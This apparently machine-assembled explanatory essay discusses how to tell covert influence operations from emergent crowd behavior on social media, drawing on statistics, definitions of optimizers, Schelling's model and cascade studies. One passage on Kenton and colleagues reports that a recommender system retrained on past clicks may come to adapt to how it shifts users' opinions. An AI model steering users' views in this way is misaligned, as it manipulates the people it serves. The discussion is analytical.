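# How to tell whether online outcomes are being steered or arise on their own

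## The question and the rival explanations

Social media platforms turn the behavior of millions of people into totals, such as how many posts carry a hashtag, how widely a story has spread, or how much support a policy seems to have. Each total is an aggregate outcome, meaning a result for a whole population. Journalists and politicians read these totals as signs of public opinion, which gives some people a reason to secretly raise or lower them. An influence operation is an organized effort to change what a population believes or does, often through accounts that hide their origin. Totals can also change without such an effort, because people react to the same events and copy one another. Their interactions can produce patterns that none of them intended, which researchers call emergent. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) describes telling orchestrated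 operations from emergent crowd behavior as "a persistent challenge" for researchers, platform designers and policy makers.

Suppose users in one country write about a million political posts a day. In an ordinary week, 2,000 posts a day carry the hashtag #FreezeFares, which calls on the government to stop a rise in train fares. A week later, 6,000 a day carry it while the total stays the same, so the hashtag's share has tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. A journalist has to decide whether to report a groundswell, and the platform's safety team has to decide whether to remove any accounts.

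### Five explanations for one surge

People usually suspect a covert operator first. For example, a political consultancy might run 2,000 accounts in the names of invented commuters, each posting the hashtag twice a day, which would produce all 4,000 extra posts. The consultancy watches the count and changes tactics when the platform blocks one. This makes it an optimizer, a process that pushes toward a target and adapts when it meets an obstacle. Platforms call such use of accounts coordinated inauthentic behavior, meaning that the accounts work together and hide either that fact or who runs them.

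But the surge does not require fake accounts. Large platforms use ranking algorithms, software that selects which posts each user sees first. Suppose engineers changed the algorithm on Monday to favor posts that draw many replies. They wanted more replies and had no view on train fares. Arguments about fares draw many replies, so more users see them. Some of those users join in with the same hashtag, and their replies move the posts higher in the ranking.

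Separate actors may also be responding to the same incentive. If the platform pays account holders by the view, and posts about fares earn well that week, hundreds of strangers can start posting #FreezeFares for the money. From outside, this looks like a plan. Courts face this problem in competition law, because rival firms often do the same thing at the same time. In a case about guitar manufacturers that had adopted similar advertising policies, the Ninth Circuit (2015), a US federal appeals court, ruled that parallel conduct that "could just as well be independent action" was not enough to support a claim of conspiracy.

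The complaints may also have a common cause in the news. If the railway announced a 12 percent fare increase on Wednesday, thousands of people had a reason to complain that day without any contact with each other. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates the idea with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's example of a touring theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady each fall ill on 17 percent of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9 percent of nights. Both are actually ill on 7.3 percent, because they eat at the same restaurants and sometimes share tainted food. Neither infects the other, so if you already know whether the food was bad, knowing that one actor is ill doesn't help you predict whether the other is.

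Reichenbach's idea of a common cause is purely statistical, so it also covers a consultancy sending instructions to 2,000 accounts. A correlation among accounts therefore cannot, on its own, distinguish the consultancy from the railway. For online behavior, it is more useful to reserve the term for things that make separate actors behave alike without any contact between them, and to treat the operator as a rival hypothesis.

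The remaining explanation is imitation plus chance. A few well-followed users happen to pick #FreezeFares on the same evening, their followers copy it, and the followers' followers copy them. With slightly different luck, a competing hashtag with the same message would have taken off. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), a survey of research on platforms, attributes many synchronized hashtag cascades to contagious emotion or group identity rather than to strategic intent. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) lists many names for imitation effects, including bandwagons, herd behavior and contagion, and explains why these effects are so hard to establish.

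Imitation and common causes are especially hard to distinguish. A later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006), compares the problem to watching a person and a mirror image move almost simultaneously. The person might be moving the image, the image might be moving the person, or something else might be moving both. An observer who knew nothing of optics could not tell which, however many people and mirrors they watched. Friendship adds another difficulty, because people tend to befriend others like themselves. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that without strong assumptions, records of who knows whom and who did what cannot separate the effect of copying a friend, the effect of resembling the friend, and the direct effect of a person's own traits. It also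 shows that very simple copying can make a choice correlate with a lasting trait that has no natural connection to it. For example, #FreezeFares could come to look like a young people's cause just because the first few users were young and had young friends.

### Mixtures, and why the answer matters

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, the railway announces its increase, some real commuters complain, the consultancy's accounts amplify them, the ranking algorithm picks up the extra replies, and more real commuters copy what they now see. Starbird and colleagues argue that many operations work roughly this way, with participants who do not know they are part of one, on platforms where crowds and algorithms can make a small push self-reinforcing.

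When a surge has a mixture of causes, there may be no tidy way to divide it among them. Suppose that the operator's accounts multiply a hashtag's traffic by 1.5 and a ranking change multiplies it by 2, so that together they raise it from 2,000 posts a day to 6,000. Without the operator there would have been 4,000 posts, so the operator accounts for 2,000. Without the ranking change there would have been 3,000, so the ranking change accounts for 3,000. These contributions add up to 5,000, although traffic rose by only 4,000. Both correctly measure how much traffic would have been lost without that cause, but they overlap because each cause increases the effect of the other.

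It is still worth finding out which causes were present, for the practical reason that Manski gives: different processes call for different policies.

| Explanation | What people were aiming at | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Covert operator | A bigger hashtag | The platform removes the accounts and discloses the operation |
| Ranking algorithm | Replies, views or time on the platform | Engineers change the ranking rule; removing accounts achieves little |
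| Same incentive | Each actor's own reward | The platform changes what it pays for |
| Common cause | Making a complaint heard | The government or the railway answers the complaint |
| Imitation plus chance | Joining in | Nobody needs to intervene, but journalists should not treat the total as a poll |

A safety team will silence 2,000 actual commuters if it wrongly suspects an operator, and will leave the consultancy free to steer opinion again if it wrongly assumes a groundswell.

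### Null models, p-values and likelihood ratios

Weighing rival explanations takes a little statistics. A hypothesis here is a claim specific enough that an analyst can work out how probable various observations would be if it were true. "A consultancy is running 2,000 accounts that each post twice a day" qualifies, but "something odd is going on" is too vague.

A null model describes what the data would look like without the thing the analyst is testing for. For #FreezeFares, the analyst might gather 1,000 past weeks from hashtags of similar size, all from periods with no known campaign, to represent ordinary activity on the platform. If the share tripled or more in 20 of those weeks, the p-value is 20 divided by 1,000, or 0.02. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's official position, informally defines a p-value as the probability,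 under a specified model, of a result "equal to or more extreme than its observed value."

The analyst calculated the 2 percent by assuming an ordinary week, so it cannot also be the probability that the week was ordinary. Even people with a lot of training confuse the two. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group. One of those studies asked two questions about whether a statistically significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. Only 12.5 percent of the statisticians and epidemiologists who took part got both right.

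A second mistake, which matters more in the search for hidden operators, is to treat a small p-value as evidence of an operator in particular. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a p-value tests every assumption in the model at once, so even a tiny one does not identify which assumption failed. The model of ordinary weeks assumes that there was no covert operator, no shock on the scale of a 12 percent fare increase and no change to the ranking algorithm, and that the analyst did not choose this hashtag because it had surged. A p-value of 0.02 counts against these assumptions taken together, so it does not rule out the explanations that involve no operator.

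To compare rival explanations directly, the analyst needs a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose 40 percent of covert campaigns of this size triple a hashtag's use, and 40 percent of large fare increases do the same. The likelihood ratio for the tripling is 0.4 divided by 0.4, which is 1. So although the tripling is surprising under the null model, it does not help the analyst decide whether the consultancy's campaign or the railway's fare increase caused it.

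Other evidence can distinguish the explanations better. The analyst finds that the surge began on Monday, two days before the railway's announcement. The probability of such an early start is perhaps 0.5 if the consultancy caused the surge, but perhaps 0.05 if the announcement did, since word would have had to leak. The ratio is now 10 in favor of the consultancy.

Bayes' rule turns that ratio into a revised opinion. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives a general form for any two hypotheses, which in terms of odds comes to this:

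odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If the analyst first thought the consultancy one-twentieth as probable as the railway's announcement, the odds were 1 to 20. Multiplying by 10 gives 10 to 20, or 1 to 2. The announcement is still twice as probable as the consultancy, even though the evidence favored the consultancy quite strongly. The conclusion therefore depends a great deal on how rare covert campaigns are to begin with.

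The calculation also compares only the two hypotheses the analyst put into it, the operator and the news. The engineers changed the ranking algorithm on Monday, which would also produce a Monday start. An analyst who leaves out that explanation can build a seemingly strong case against the operator from evidence that points to the algorithm change.

Even a sound probability does not settle what to do. *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a critical blog post from Error Statistics, lists three questions that the statistician Richard Royall separates: what to believe, how to act, and whether the data are evidence for a claim. The likelihood ratio addresses the evidence question. Deciding what to believe also requires the starting odds, and deciding how to act requires considering the consequences of being wrong. At odds of 1 to 2, a safety team might reasonably keep investigating,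 but a mass ban would be hard to defend.

### When no single account looks odd

An account that posted #FreezeFares 4,000 times a day would be easy to spot. Investigators have traditionally looked for such outliers, including accounts that post around the clock and profiles that use someone else's photograph. Diffuse optimization, which is steering through many small actions that each look ordinary, removes that clue. Each of the consultancy's accounts posts about train fares twice a day, as an annoyed commuter might, so an investigator who reads the accounts one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

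The remaining evidence is in the relationships among accounts. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, note that participants in a coordinated effort may share links, amplify the same posts, act at the same moments or use similar language "without having unusual individual profiles." But resemblance can be misleading, because popularity also produces it. Two strangers who both reshare the week's most popular fare posts will have similar records, and so will any two people who post a great deal. An analyst therefore has to ask whether accounts resemble each other more than the popularity of the material and their own activity would predict. That expected resemblance is another null model, and a more demanding one than a count of ordinary weeks.

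Weak clues can, in principle, add up to strong evidence if they are independent, but they almost never are. Suppose each of the 2,000 accounts, taken alone, gives a likelihood ratio of 1.01 in favor of a covert operator, which is almost no evidence. If the clues were independent, the analyst could multiply these ratios and get a combined ratio of more than 400 million. But if the accounts share a slight oddity because they all responded to one announcement, multiplying counts a single clue 2,000 times. Much of the difficulty in detecting diffuse steering is in knowing how many separate pieces of evidence there are.

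### Four separate questions

"Was it steered?" bundles together several questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether the accounts acted together at all. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts an example from the philosopher John Searle. People scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as members of a dance company performing a piece. They are acting together only in the second case. Online records mostly show individual actions, the equivalent of these movements. Users can come to behave similarly without coordinating, a process that *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) calls "organic synchronization."

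Even if the accounts did act together, it doesn't follow that anyone directed them. Members of a rail passengers' group may have agreed in an open chat to post at eight every morning, with nobody in charge. That is coordination, and in most countries it is ordinary politics. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for studying coordinated AI agents on the site Moltbook, comes with a warning that grassroots organizing can leave similar traces, and that detected coordination is a "risk signal" and does not establish intent.

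If somebody did direct the accounts, the next step is to identify who it was, which investigators call attribution. Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025) observe in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* that scholars have given attribution little attention compared with detection. Attribution is difficult partly because clients usually outsource such campaigns, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research center. Investigators may therefore find evidence that identifies the consultancy but not the client who paid it.

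The last question is whether any of this changed the outcome. *Just the tip of the iceberg?* (Milzner, Thiele and Gong, 2025), a review of 83 studies, treats influence as a separate step from the covert operation and its implementation. The answer depends on which outcome is meant. The consultancy's 4,000 daily posts directly raise the hashtag's share, but they may not change commuters' opinions about fares, particularly if the fake accounts mostly talked to each other. To measure the effect, an analyst would have to compare that week with the same week without the fake accounts, which nobody can observe. The ranking change, by contrast, could shift what a whole country argues about without any two accounts acting together, so an investigator who looked only for coordination would find none and might wrongly conclude that nothing had steered the result.

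## What makes a process an optimizer

A consultancy that runs fake accounts to push a hashtag has a goal, while a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl doesn't, even though it gets there every time. Several researchers, most of them interested in AI safety, have tried to define this difference exactly. Their definitions differ mainly in what an observer would have to see before calling something an optimizer. We can compare them by applying each to the same six examples: the ball, a thermostat, a market price, a ranking algorithm, a joke that spreads because people like it, and a paid troll team like the consultancy's.

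### Hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, starts from the outcome. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes by how much the suspected optimizer would like them, then finds the share that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The result is in bits:

optimization power = log₂(1 ÷ share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, and each further bit halves the size of the target.

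In the earlier example, #FreezeFares at least tripled in 20 of 1,000 ordinary weeks, or 2 percent. For someone who wanted the hashtag to grow, tripling in a week scores about 5.6 bits. For the railway, which presumably wanted it to fade, the same week scores at most 0.03 bits, because at least 98 percent of weeks were better. The analyst therefore has to know or guess what the suspect wants before measuring anything.

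The analyst also needs a baseline, meaning the probability of each outcome without the optimizer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, describes it as what we would expect if we did nothing or took some default action. Suppose we divide the bowl into 1,024 equal patches and the ball comes to rest in the lowest. This outcome scores 10 bits if the baseline makes every patch equally likely, but zero if the baseline includes gravity, because the ball was then bound to end up there. The score for a price, a joke or a hashtag also depends on which ordinary causes the baseline includes.

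The 5.6 bits are the p-value of 0.02 on another scale, so they have the same weakness. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay gives an example. If we knew that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

Another danger is inventing the goal afterwards. After 30 coin flips, anyone can claim that some mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky replies that it takes information to specify what the mind wants and how powerful it is. The claim is worth making only if it improves our predictions by more than that amount of information. An analyst who uses Monday's surge to infer that the consultancy wants a bigger hashtag cannot also count that surge as confirmation, and has to use the theory to predict something new, such as what will happen on Thursday.

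### Returning after a disturbance

Another approach is to disturb the system and see whether it recovers. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from any point in a larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by making a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still arrive at 1.414. Moving balls on a billiard table do not qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

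This definition doesn't require a baseline or a mind. It includes a thermostat, which brings a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, and also the ball in the bowl. Flint accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball rolling down a valley recovers from a push but stops at a barrier. If we add a robot built to get the ball to the bottom, it lifts the ball over the barrier. The system with the robot recovers from more kinds of disturbance, so it optimizes more strongly.

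Flint also asks how easily a system can be given a new target. Changing a few entries in the robot's memory would make it take the ball somewhere else, but no similarly small change would redirect a ball rolling on its own. The consultancy is like the robot, since a new client could have it promoting a different hashtag within a week. Redirecting thousands of annoyed commuters would take much more than a new client.

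The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in a review published with Flint's essay, objects that the definition is just what mathematicians call an attractor, and that it omits learning. An agent that learns can steer toward its goal in many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. Kosoy argues that if the definition doesn't require this ability, bacteria count as optimizing for infection and runaway global warming as optimizing for heat.

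### Agent or device

We could instead ask which kind of description best predicts what a system does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds. A device description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually picks actions that serve it. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule gives:

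probability of an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over the possible agent descriptions, and D is the same average for device descriptions. If A is 0.003 and D is 0.001, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.75. In the most general version, shorter descriptions get more weight.

A falling stone counts as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, while Newton's laws explain it directly. A thermostat could be either a device or an agent, since "heat when the room is cold" is about as short as "keep the room near 20 degrees." The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, looks much more like an agent, because a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. The same is true of a ranking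 algorithm built on a large learned model, which we can describe as picking posts that draw replies. For the joke, "people forward what amuses them" is already a short explanation, and adding that the joke wants to spread doesn't improve it.

One half is a high starting probability for an agent. The analyst of #FreezeFares began with odds of 1 to 20 against the consultancy, and anyone using this method on real accounts would need to start from similar odds.

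### Would it have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection, that a method based only on actual behavior can mistake an accident for a choice. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as one picked for the job, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers cared less about cost. The paper defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently.

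Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent on its own, but the thermostat and its designers together are, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. The same applies to a script that posts #FreezeFares twice a day. It will keep posting after the posts stop being useful, until the consultancy's staff notice and rewrite it. An investigator who watches only the script, or watches for only an hour, will see no adaptation.

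Whether a recommendation system is an optimizer can depend on details that outsiders don't see. Some researchers had proposed rewarding these systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that they would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that this may fail if engineers train the model on past clicks. If people began to respond to recommendations differently, the click data would change, which would change the model's predictions and then the recommendations. The system would be adapting to how it influences people, even if its engineers had meant to prevent that.

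MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the yes-or-no question into a score. The analyst draws up a causal model, which specifies what affects what, and chooses which variables to treat as decisions and which as the target. The analyst then predicts the decisions by assuming that the system pursues the target with some level of success and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better this predicts the actual decisions than uniform guessing does:

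score = average log probability from the goal − average log probability from guessing

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right with equal probability. If it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, its score is −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.19. If it always goes toward the cheese, its score is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A system that cannot affect the target scores zero.

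The score depends on the goal being tested, which helps separate a joke's fans from its promoters. Suppose a commuter sends a joke about late trains only to the half of their friends who would enjoy it. The commuter scores 0.69 for the goal of matching jokes to friends who like them. They score zero for the goal of spreading the joke as widely as possible, because that goal predicts their choices no better than coin flips would. A paid account that sends the joke to everyone scores zero for matching and 0.69 for spreading.

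The score only compares behavior with guessing, so a ball that always rolls toward the middle of a bowl can also score 0.69. Success at an easier task also earns a lower score. When MacDermott and colleagues lengthened the goal area in a simple simulated world from one square to four, the best strategy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9. To calculate the score, a researcher must also be able to try out different behavior in the same environment, which a collection of posts alone doesn't allow.

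The table shows how the six examples fare, leaving out Yudkowsky's measure because its result depends on the baseline in every row.

| Process | Recovers from a disturbance? | Better described as | Acts differently if its effects change? | Does a goal predict it better than guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Yes | Device | No | Yes, reaching the bottom |
| Thermostat | Yes | Either | Only together with its designers | Yes, a steady temperature |
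| Market price | Yes | Either | The traders do | Yes, matching supply to demand |
| Ranking algorithm | Yes, for replies | Agent, if it uses a large learned model | Yes, if engineers keep retraining it | Yes, more replies |
| Popular joke | Yes, while people like it | Device | The people sharing it do | Amusing friends, but not spreading the joke |
| Paid troll team | Yes, while the money lasts | Agent | Yes | Yes, a bigger hashtag |

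### The trouble with markets

Suppose bread in a town usually sells for about £2 a loaf. A rumor of shortage pushes the price to £3, so bakers bake more, shoppers buy less, and the price falls back. If the price drops to £1, bakers cut production and it rises again. The price returns to a narrow range from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances, which is all Flint's definition requires. But nobody is aiming for £2, since the bakers would like a higher price and the shoppers a lower one.

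Online totals can behave the same way. If the platform deletes 2,000 #FreezeFares posts and the count is back to normal the next day, the consultancy may have replaced them, or commuters who are still angry about fares may have posted again. Resistance to disturbance shows that something keeps producing the outcome, but not that anyone is steering it.

Kenton and colleagues' definition handles the market better because it locates the adaptation in the traders, but this works only if the traders are in the model. If an analyst leaves out a decision, their method labels the decision's immediate effects as decisions instead. An analyst who records bread prices but not what the traders do could conclude that the price is an agent. Anyone who studies a hashtag through its daily total, without data on individual accounts, could make the same mistake.

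### What a claim of steering needs

A claim that someone steered an aggregate outcome must therefore meet two further conditions. One is that the person steering has a target that the ordinary participants do not share. Commuters post because they want cheaper trains or just want to complain, but the consultancy wants a large number next to #FreezeFares and would want it even if fares were falling. The price of bread fails this condition because nobody is aiming for £2. The rail passengers' group that openly agrees to post at eight every morning also fails it, because everyone taking part wants the hashtag to trend. Its members are coordinating, but nobody is steering them toward something they did not choose.

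Establishing who shares a goal can be hard. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method merges separate agents into one if they have the same goal. It would therefore show the passengers' group and a consultancy with many employees as one agent each. An investigator would need other evidence, such as payments or instructions, to tell the two apart.

The ranking algorithm meets the condition for replies but not for #FreezeFares. Its engineers want replies, which few users care about for their own sake, so it may well be steering users toward posts that start arguments. But it has no target for #FreezeFares, and it would show people football instead if football began to draw more replies than train fares.

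The other condition is adaptation, which means that when something blocks the route to the target, the suspect finds another, as the robot does at the barrier. Blocking the hashtag would be a poor test, since real commuters might also switch to #FaresFreeze. A better test, based on Kenton and colleagues' definition, is to change what the posts achieve without stopping anyone from posting. Suppose the platform leaves every #FreezeFares post visible but stops counting them toward its list of trending topics. Most commuters can still complain and have little reason to change what they do. The consultancy is watching the list, so it will probably try a new hashtag or start writing to journalists. A lack of response would not clear the consultancy, which may not have noticed yet.

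An optimizer must both have a target for the outcome and adapt its actions to reach it. If the government caps the price of a loaf at £1.50, bakers may make loaves smaller or charge for the bag. They adapt to protect their own profits, but none has a target for the price of bread. Someone who wants #FreezeFares at the top of the list, and posts the same sentence every morning whatever happens, has a target but doesn't adapt.

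A suspect can meet both conditions and still fail to change public opinion. The consultancy's staff would then be agents under Kenton and colleagues' definition, but there would be no optimizing system for public opinion in Flint's sense.

### Selection and control

Demski (2019) argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimizer" for two kinds of process. Selection means trying many options, scoring each one and keeping the best. Trying a bad option does no harm, because only the final choice matters. Control means acting in the world, where there is only one attempt and each step affects what is possible next. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which follows a single path and has to correct its course as it goes.

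A ranking algorithm mainly selects. It scores many candidate posts and shows each user the top few. A thermostat controls, and so does a troll team, since one clumsy post can soon expose its accounts. Selection and control often occur together. A chess program has to play one game well, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. Similarly, a consultancy might test twenty slogans on small audiences and build its campaign around the winner. The joke about late trains may also be a product of selection, if people made dozens of versions and passed on the funniest, though nobody was in charge of the selection.

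Demski admits to still being somewhat confused about the distinction, and suggests that it may separate two ways of analyzing a system more than two kinds of system. The distinction still affects what evidence is available. When a process selects, the rejected options exist, often with their scores, so there is a fairly objective baseline for judging how unusual the winner was. A platform that records the posts its algorithm passed over can check what the algorithm favored. A troll team leaves no such record, so an analyst has to estimate what people would have posted without the team.

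## How patterns arise online without anyone aiming at them

The price of bread stays near £2 although no baker or shopper is aiming for that price. Philosophers call an account of how this happens an invisible-hand explanation, after the economist Adam Smith's image for markets that coordinate people pursuing their own interests. Edna Ullmann-Margalit set out the idea in *Invisible-hand explanations* (1978). Such an explanation traces, stage by stage, how the actions of individuals with ordinary goals produce a pattern that looks designed.

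Ullmann-Margalit required that the individuals neither foresee nor intend the result. Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, considers this too strict. Traders may foresee that the price of beets will rise, and may even try to push it up, but none of them has any real power over it. Curren requires only that no person or group combine the foresight, effort and power to produce the result. This looser condition suits social media better, because many commuters who post #FreezeFares hope that it will trend and can see that it might, but none of them could make it trend alone.

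### Mild preferences, sharp divisions

Ullmann-Margalit's most detailed example is a model by the economist Thomas Schelling that needs only pencil and paper. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), Schelling lines up 35 people marked as stars and 35 marked as zeros in random order. Each person's neighbors are the four people on each side, and each person wants at least half of them to be of their own kind. Everyone would be content if stars and zeros alternated, so this preference is compatible with thorough mixing.

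In Schelling's random line, 26 people are discontented at the start. Working from left to right, each in turn moves to the nearest spot where at least half of the neighbors are like them. The first to move is the star in second place, since only one of its five neighbors is a star. It passes six people and squeezes in where four of its eight neighbors are stars. Every move also changes the neighborhoods that the person leaves and joins. Some discontented people find that they no longer need to move, and some contented ones lose neighbors of their own kind. Here is the line at the start and after one round, with an x for each star:

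```
0x000xx0x00xx00xxx0xx0xx00xx00xx00xx0x0x00xxx0xx00000xxx000x00xx0x0xx0
00000000xxxx0xxxxxxxxx0000xx000x0x0xxx0xxxxxxxxx0000000000000000xxxxxx
```

Eight people are newly discontented after this round. Once they move, everyone is content, and the line consists of six solid blocks averaging about 12 people each. People wanted half of their neighbors to be like them, and on average 81.5 percent are. Thirty of the 70 have no neighbor of the other kind.

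Schelling also tried the model on a checkerboard with different preferences. In one version, everyone wanted at least half of their neighbors to be like them. In another, they wanted three neighbors of their own kind and didn't care how many of the other kind lived nearby. The two boards ended up about equally segregated. Schelling concluded that we usually cannot infer people's motives from the overall pattern. So an analyst who finds two sets of accounts that never talk to each other can't tell from that alone whether the users dislike each other, mildly prefer familiar company, or follow an organizer's instructions.

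Schelling's model shows that division can arise without an organizer, but it doesn't show that any particular division arose that way. Schelling deliberately left out organized discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and accepted that both might matter more than individual choice. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America actually began. Similarly, an analyst who offers an invisible-hand explanation of a hashtag would have to show that real users had the preferences the explanation assumes and acted on them in the order it requires.

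### The same songs in eight worlds

When one song or hashtag becomes far more popular than its rivals, we normally can't tell whether it was much better, somebody promoted it, or neither, because we see events unfold only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running the same market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to play, rate and download.

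Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads measured each song's appeal when people choose independently. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds," where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and ran separately from the others. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a randomly ordered grid. The second time, participants in the eight worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

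The researchers compared the worlds using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when a single song has them all. For example, four songs with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of downloads have a Gini of 0.25. If one song has 70 percent and the others have 10 percent each, it is 0.45. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the group that chose independently. The worlds were also more unequal in the second experiment, which used a ranked list, than in the first.

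The winners also differed between worlds. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Appeal still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Within a single world, the winner would have seemed an obvious hit in retrospect because so many people agreed on it.

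Lopsided and surprising winners are therefore normal when people can see what others choose. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* reports that a small fraction of posts gets most of the engagement on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and that pages with few followers sometimes outperform established news outlets. If #FreezeFares starts with an obscure account and beats a dozen similar hashtags, that is about what we would expect without a consultancy, so its win is little evidence that one was involved (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

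But the same process can help a manipulator. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity ranking so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A consultancy that inflates a count early could benefit in the same way, and the later posts would come from real commuters copying one another. How much of a winner's lead comes from chance copying and how much from a consistent advantage is a separate statistical question.

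### Shocks from outside and growth from within

Copying also affects how attention rises and falls over time. Someone who watches a video may send it to friends, who watch it and send it on. Statisticians call a process self-exciting when each event makes further events more likely. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, modeled YouTube views this way:

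λ(t) = V(t) + Σ μᵢ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the rate of views at time t. V(t) is the part of that rate caused by outside events, such as a newspaper mentioning the video. The sum adds up the effects of earlier views. Viewer i, who watched at time tᵢ, will eventually lead μᵢ other people to watch, and φ describes how long those people take to do so.

The average value of μ, the number of further views each view leads to, matters most. Suppose a newspaper sends 100 people to a video. If μ averages 0.5, those 100 views lead to 50 more, then 25 and so on, for a total of 200. At 0.9 the total is 1,000, and at 0.99 it is 10,000. The same mention can therefore lead to hundreds of views or thousands, depending on how ready people are to share the video.

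Many people watch a link the same day, but some get to it weeks later. The model assumes that the chance of a delay of length t falls off as 1/t^(1+θ), where θ is between 0 and 1. If there is little sharing, views after an outside shock fade at this rate. If the average μ is close to 1, they fade more slowly, because late viewers bring in even later ones. Bursts that grow by word of mouth without an outside shock fade slowest, and they rise before the peak in much the same way as they fall after it.

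Crane and Sornette tested these predictions on nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90 percent had little activity or only random ups and downs. The other 500,000 or so had bursts in which views declined roughly as 1/t^p, where t is the time since the peak. The values of p clustered around 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which match the three predictions if θ is 0.4. The last column of the table, calculated from those values, shows how much faster some bursts fade than others.

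| Kind of burst | Before the peak | Predicted p | Daily views 10 days after the peak, relative to day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, little sharing | Very little growth | 1 + θ = 1.4 | 4 percent |
| Outside shock, heavy sharing | Very little growth | 1 − θ = 0.6 | 25 percent |
| Growth from within | Gradual growth | 1 − 2θ = 0.2 | 63 percent |

Some of this separation follows from the method. Crane and Sornette first sorted the bursts by the share of a video's total views that fell on its peak day, and a burst that fades quickly will have a large share of its views on that day. Stronger evidence for the model is that a single value of θ fits all three groups, and that the slow-fading videos grew more before their peaks, as the model predicts.

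An analyst could plot #FreezeFares in the same way. A sudden jump would suggest a cause outside the conversation but would not identify that cause, which need not be an optimizer. Crane and Sornette give the example of the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, after which searches for "tsunami" jumped at once and then declined slowly. The tsunami had no target for search traffic and could not have adjusted if people had searched for something else. *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* describes an experiment in which a published interview raised downloads from less than one a day to several tens a day. A railway's fare announcement could cause a similar jump in the hashtag's use, and so could a consultancy that switched on 2,000 accounts one morning.

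Gradual growth doesn't rule out an optimizer either. Crane and Sornette contrast searches about the tsunami with searches for a Harry Potter film, which built up before its release and then declined almost symmetrically. They attribute this shape to word of mouth, but film studios spend heavily to get people talking before a release. A consultancy could similarly add a few accounts each day so that its campaign looked like a growing conversation. *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences* also describes outside and inside causes as "intimately entangled" most of the time.

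### A platform full of simulated users

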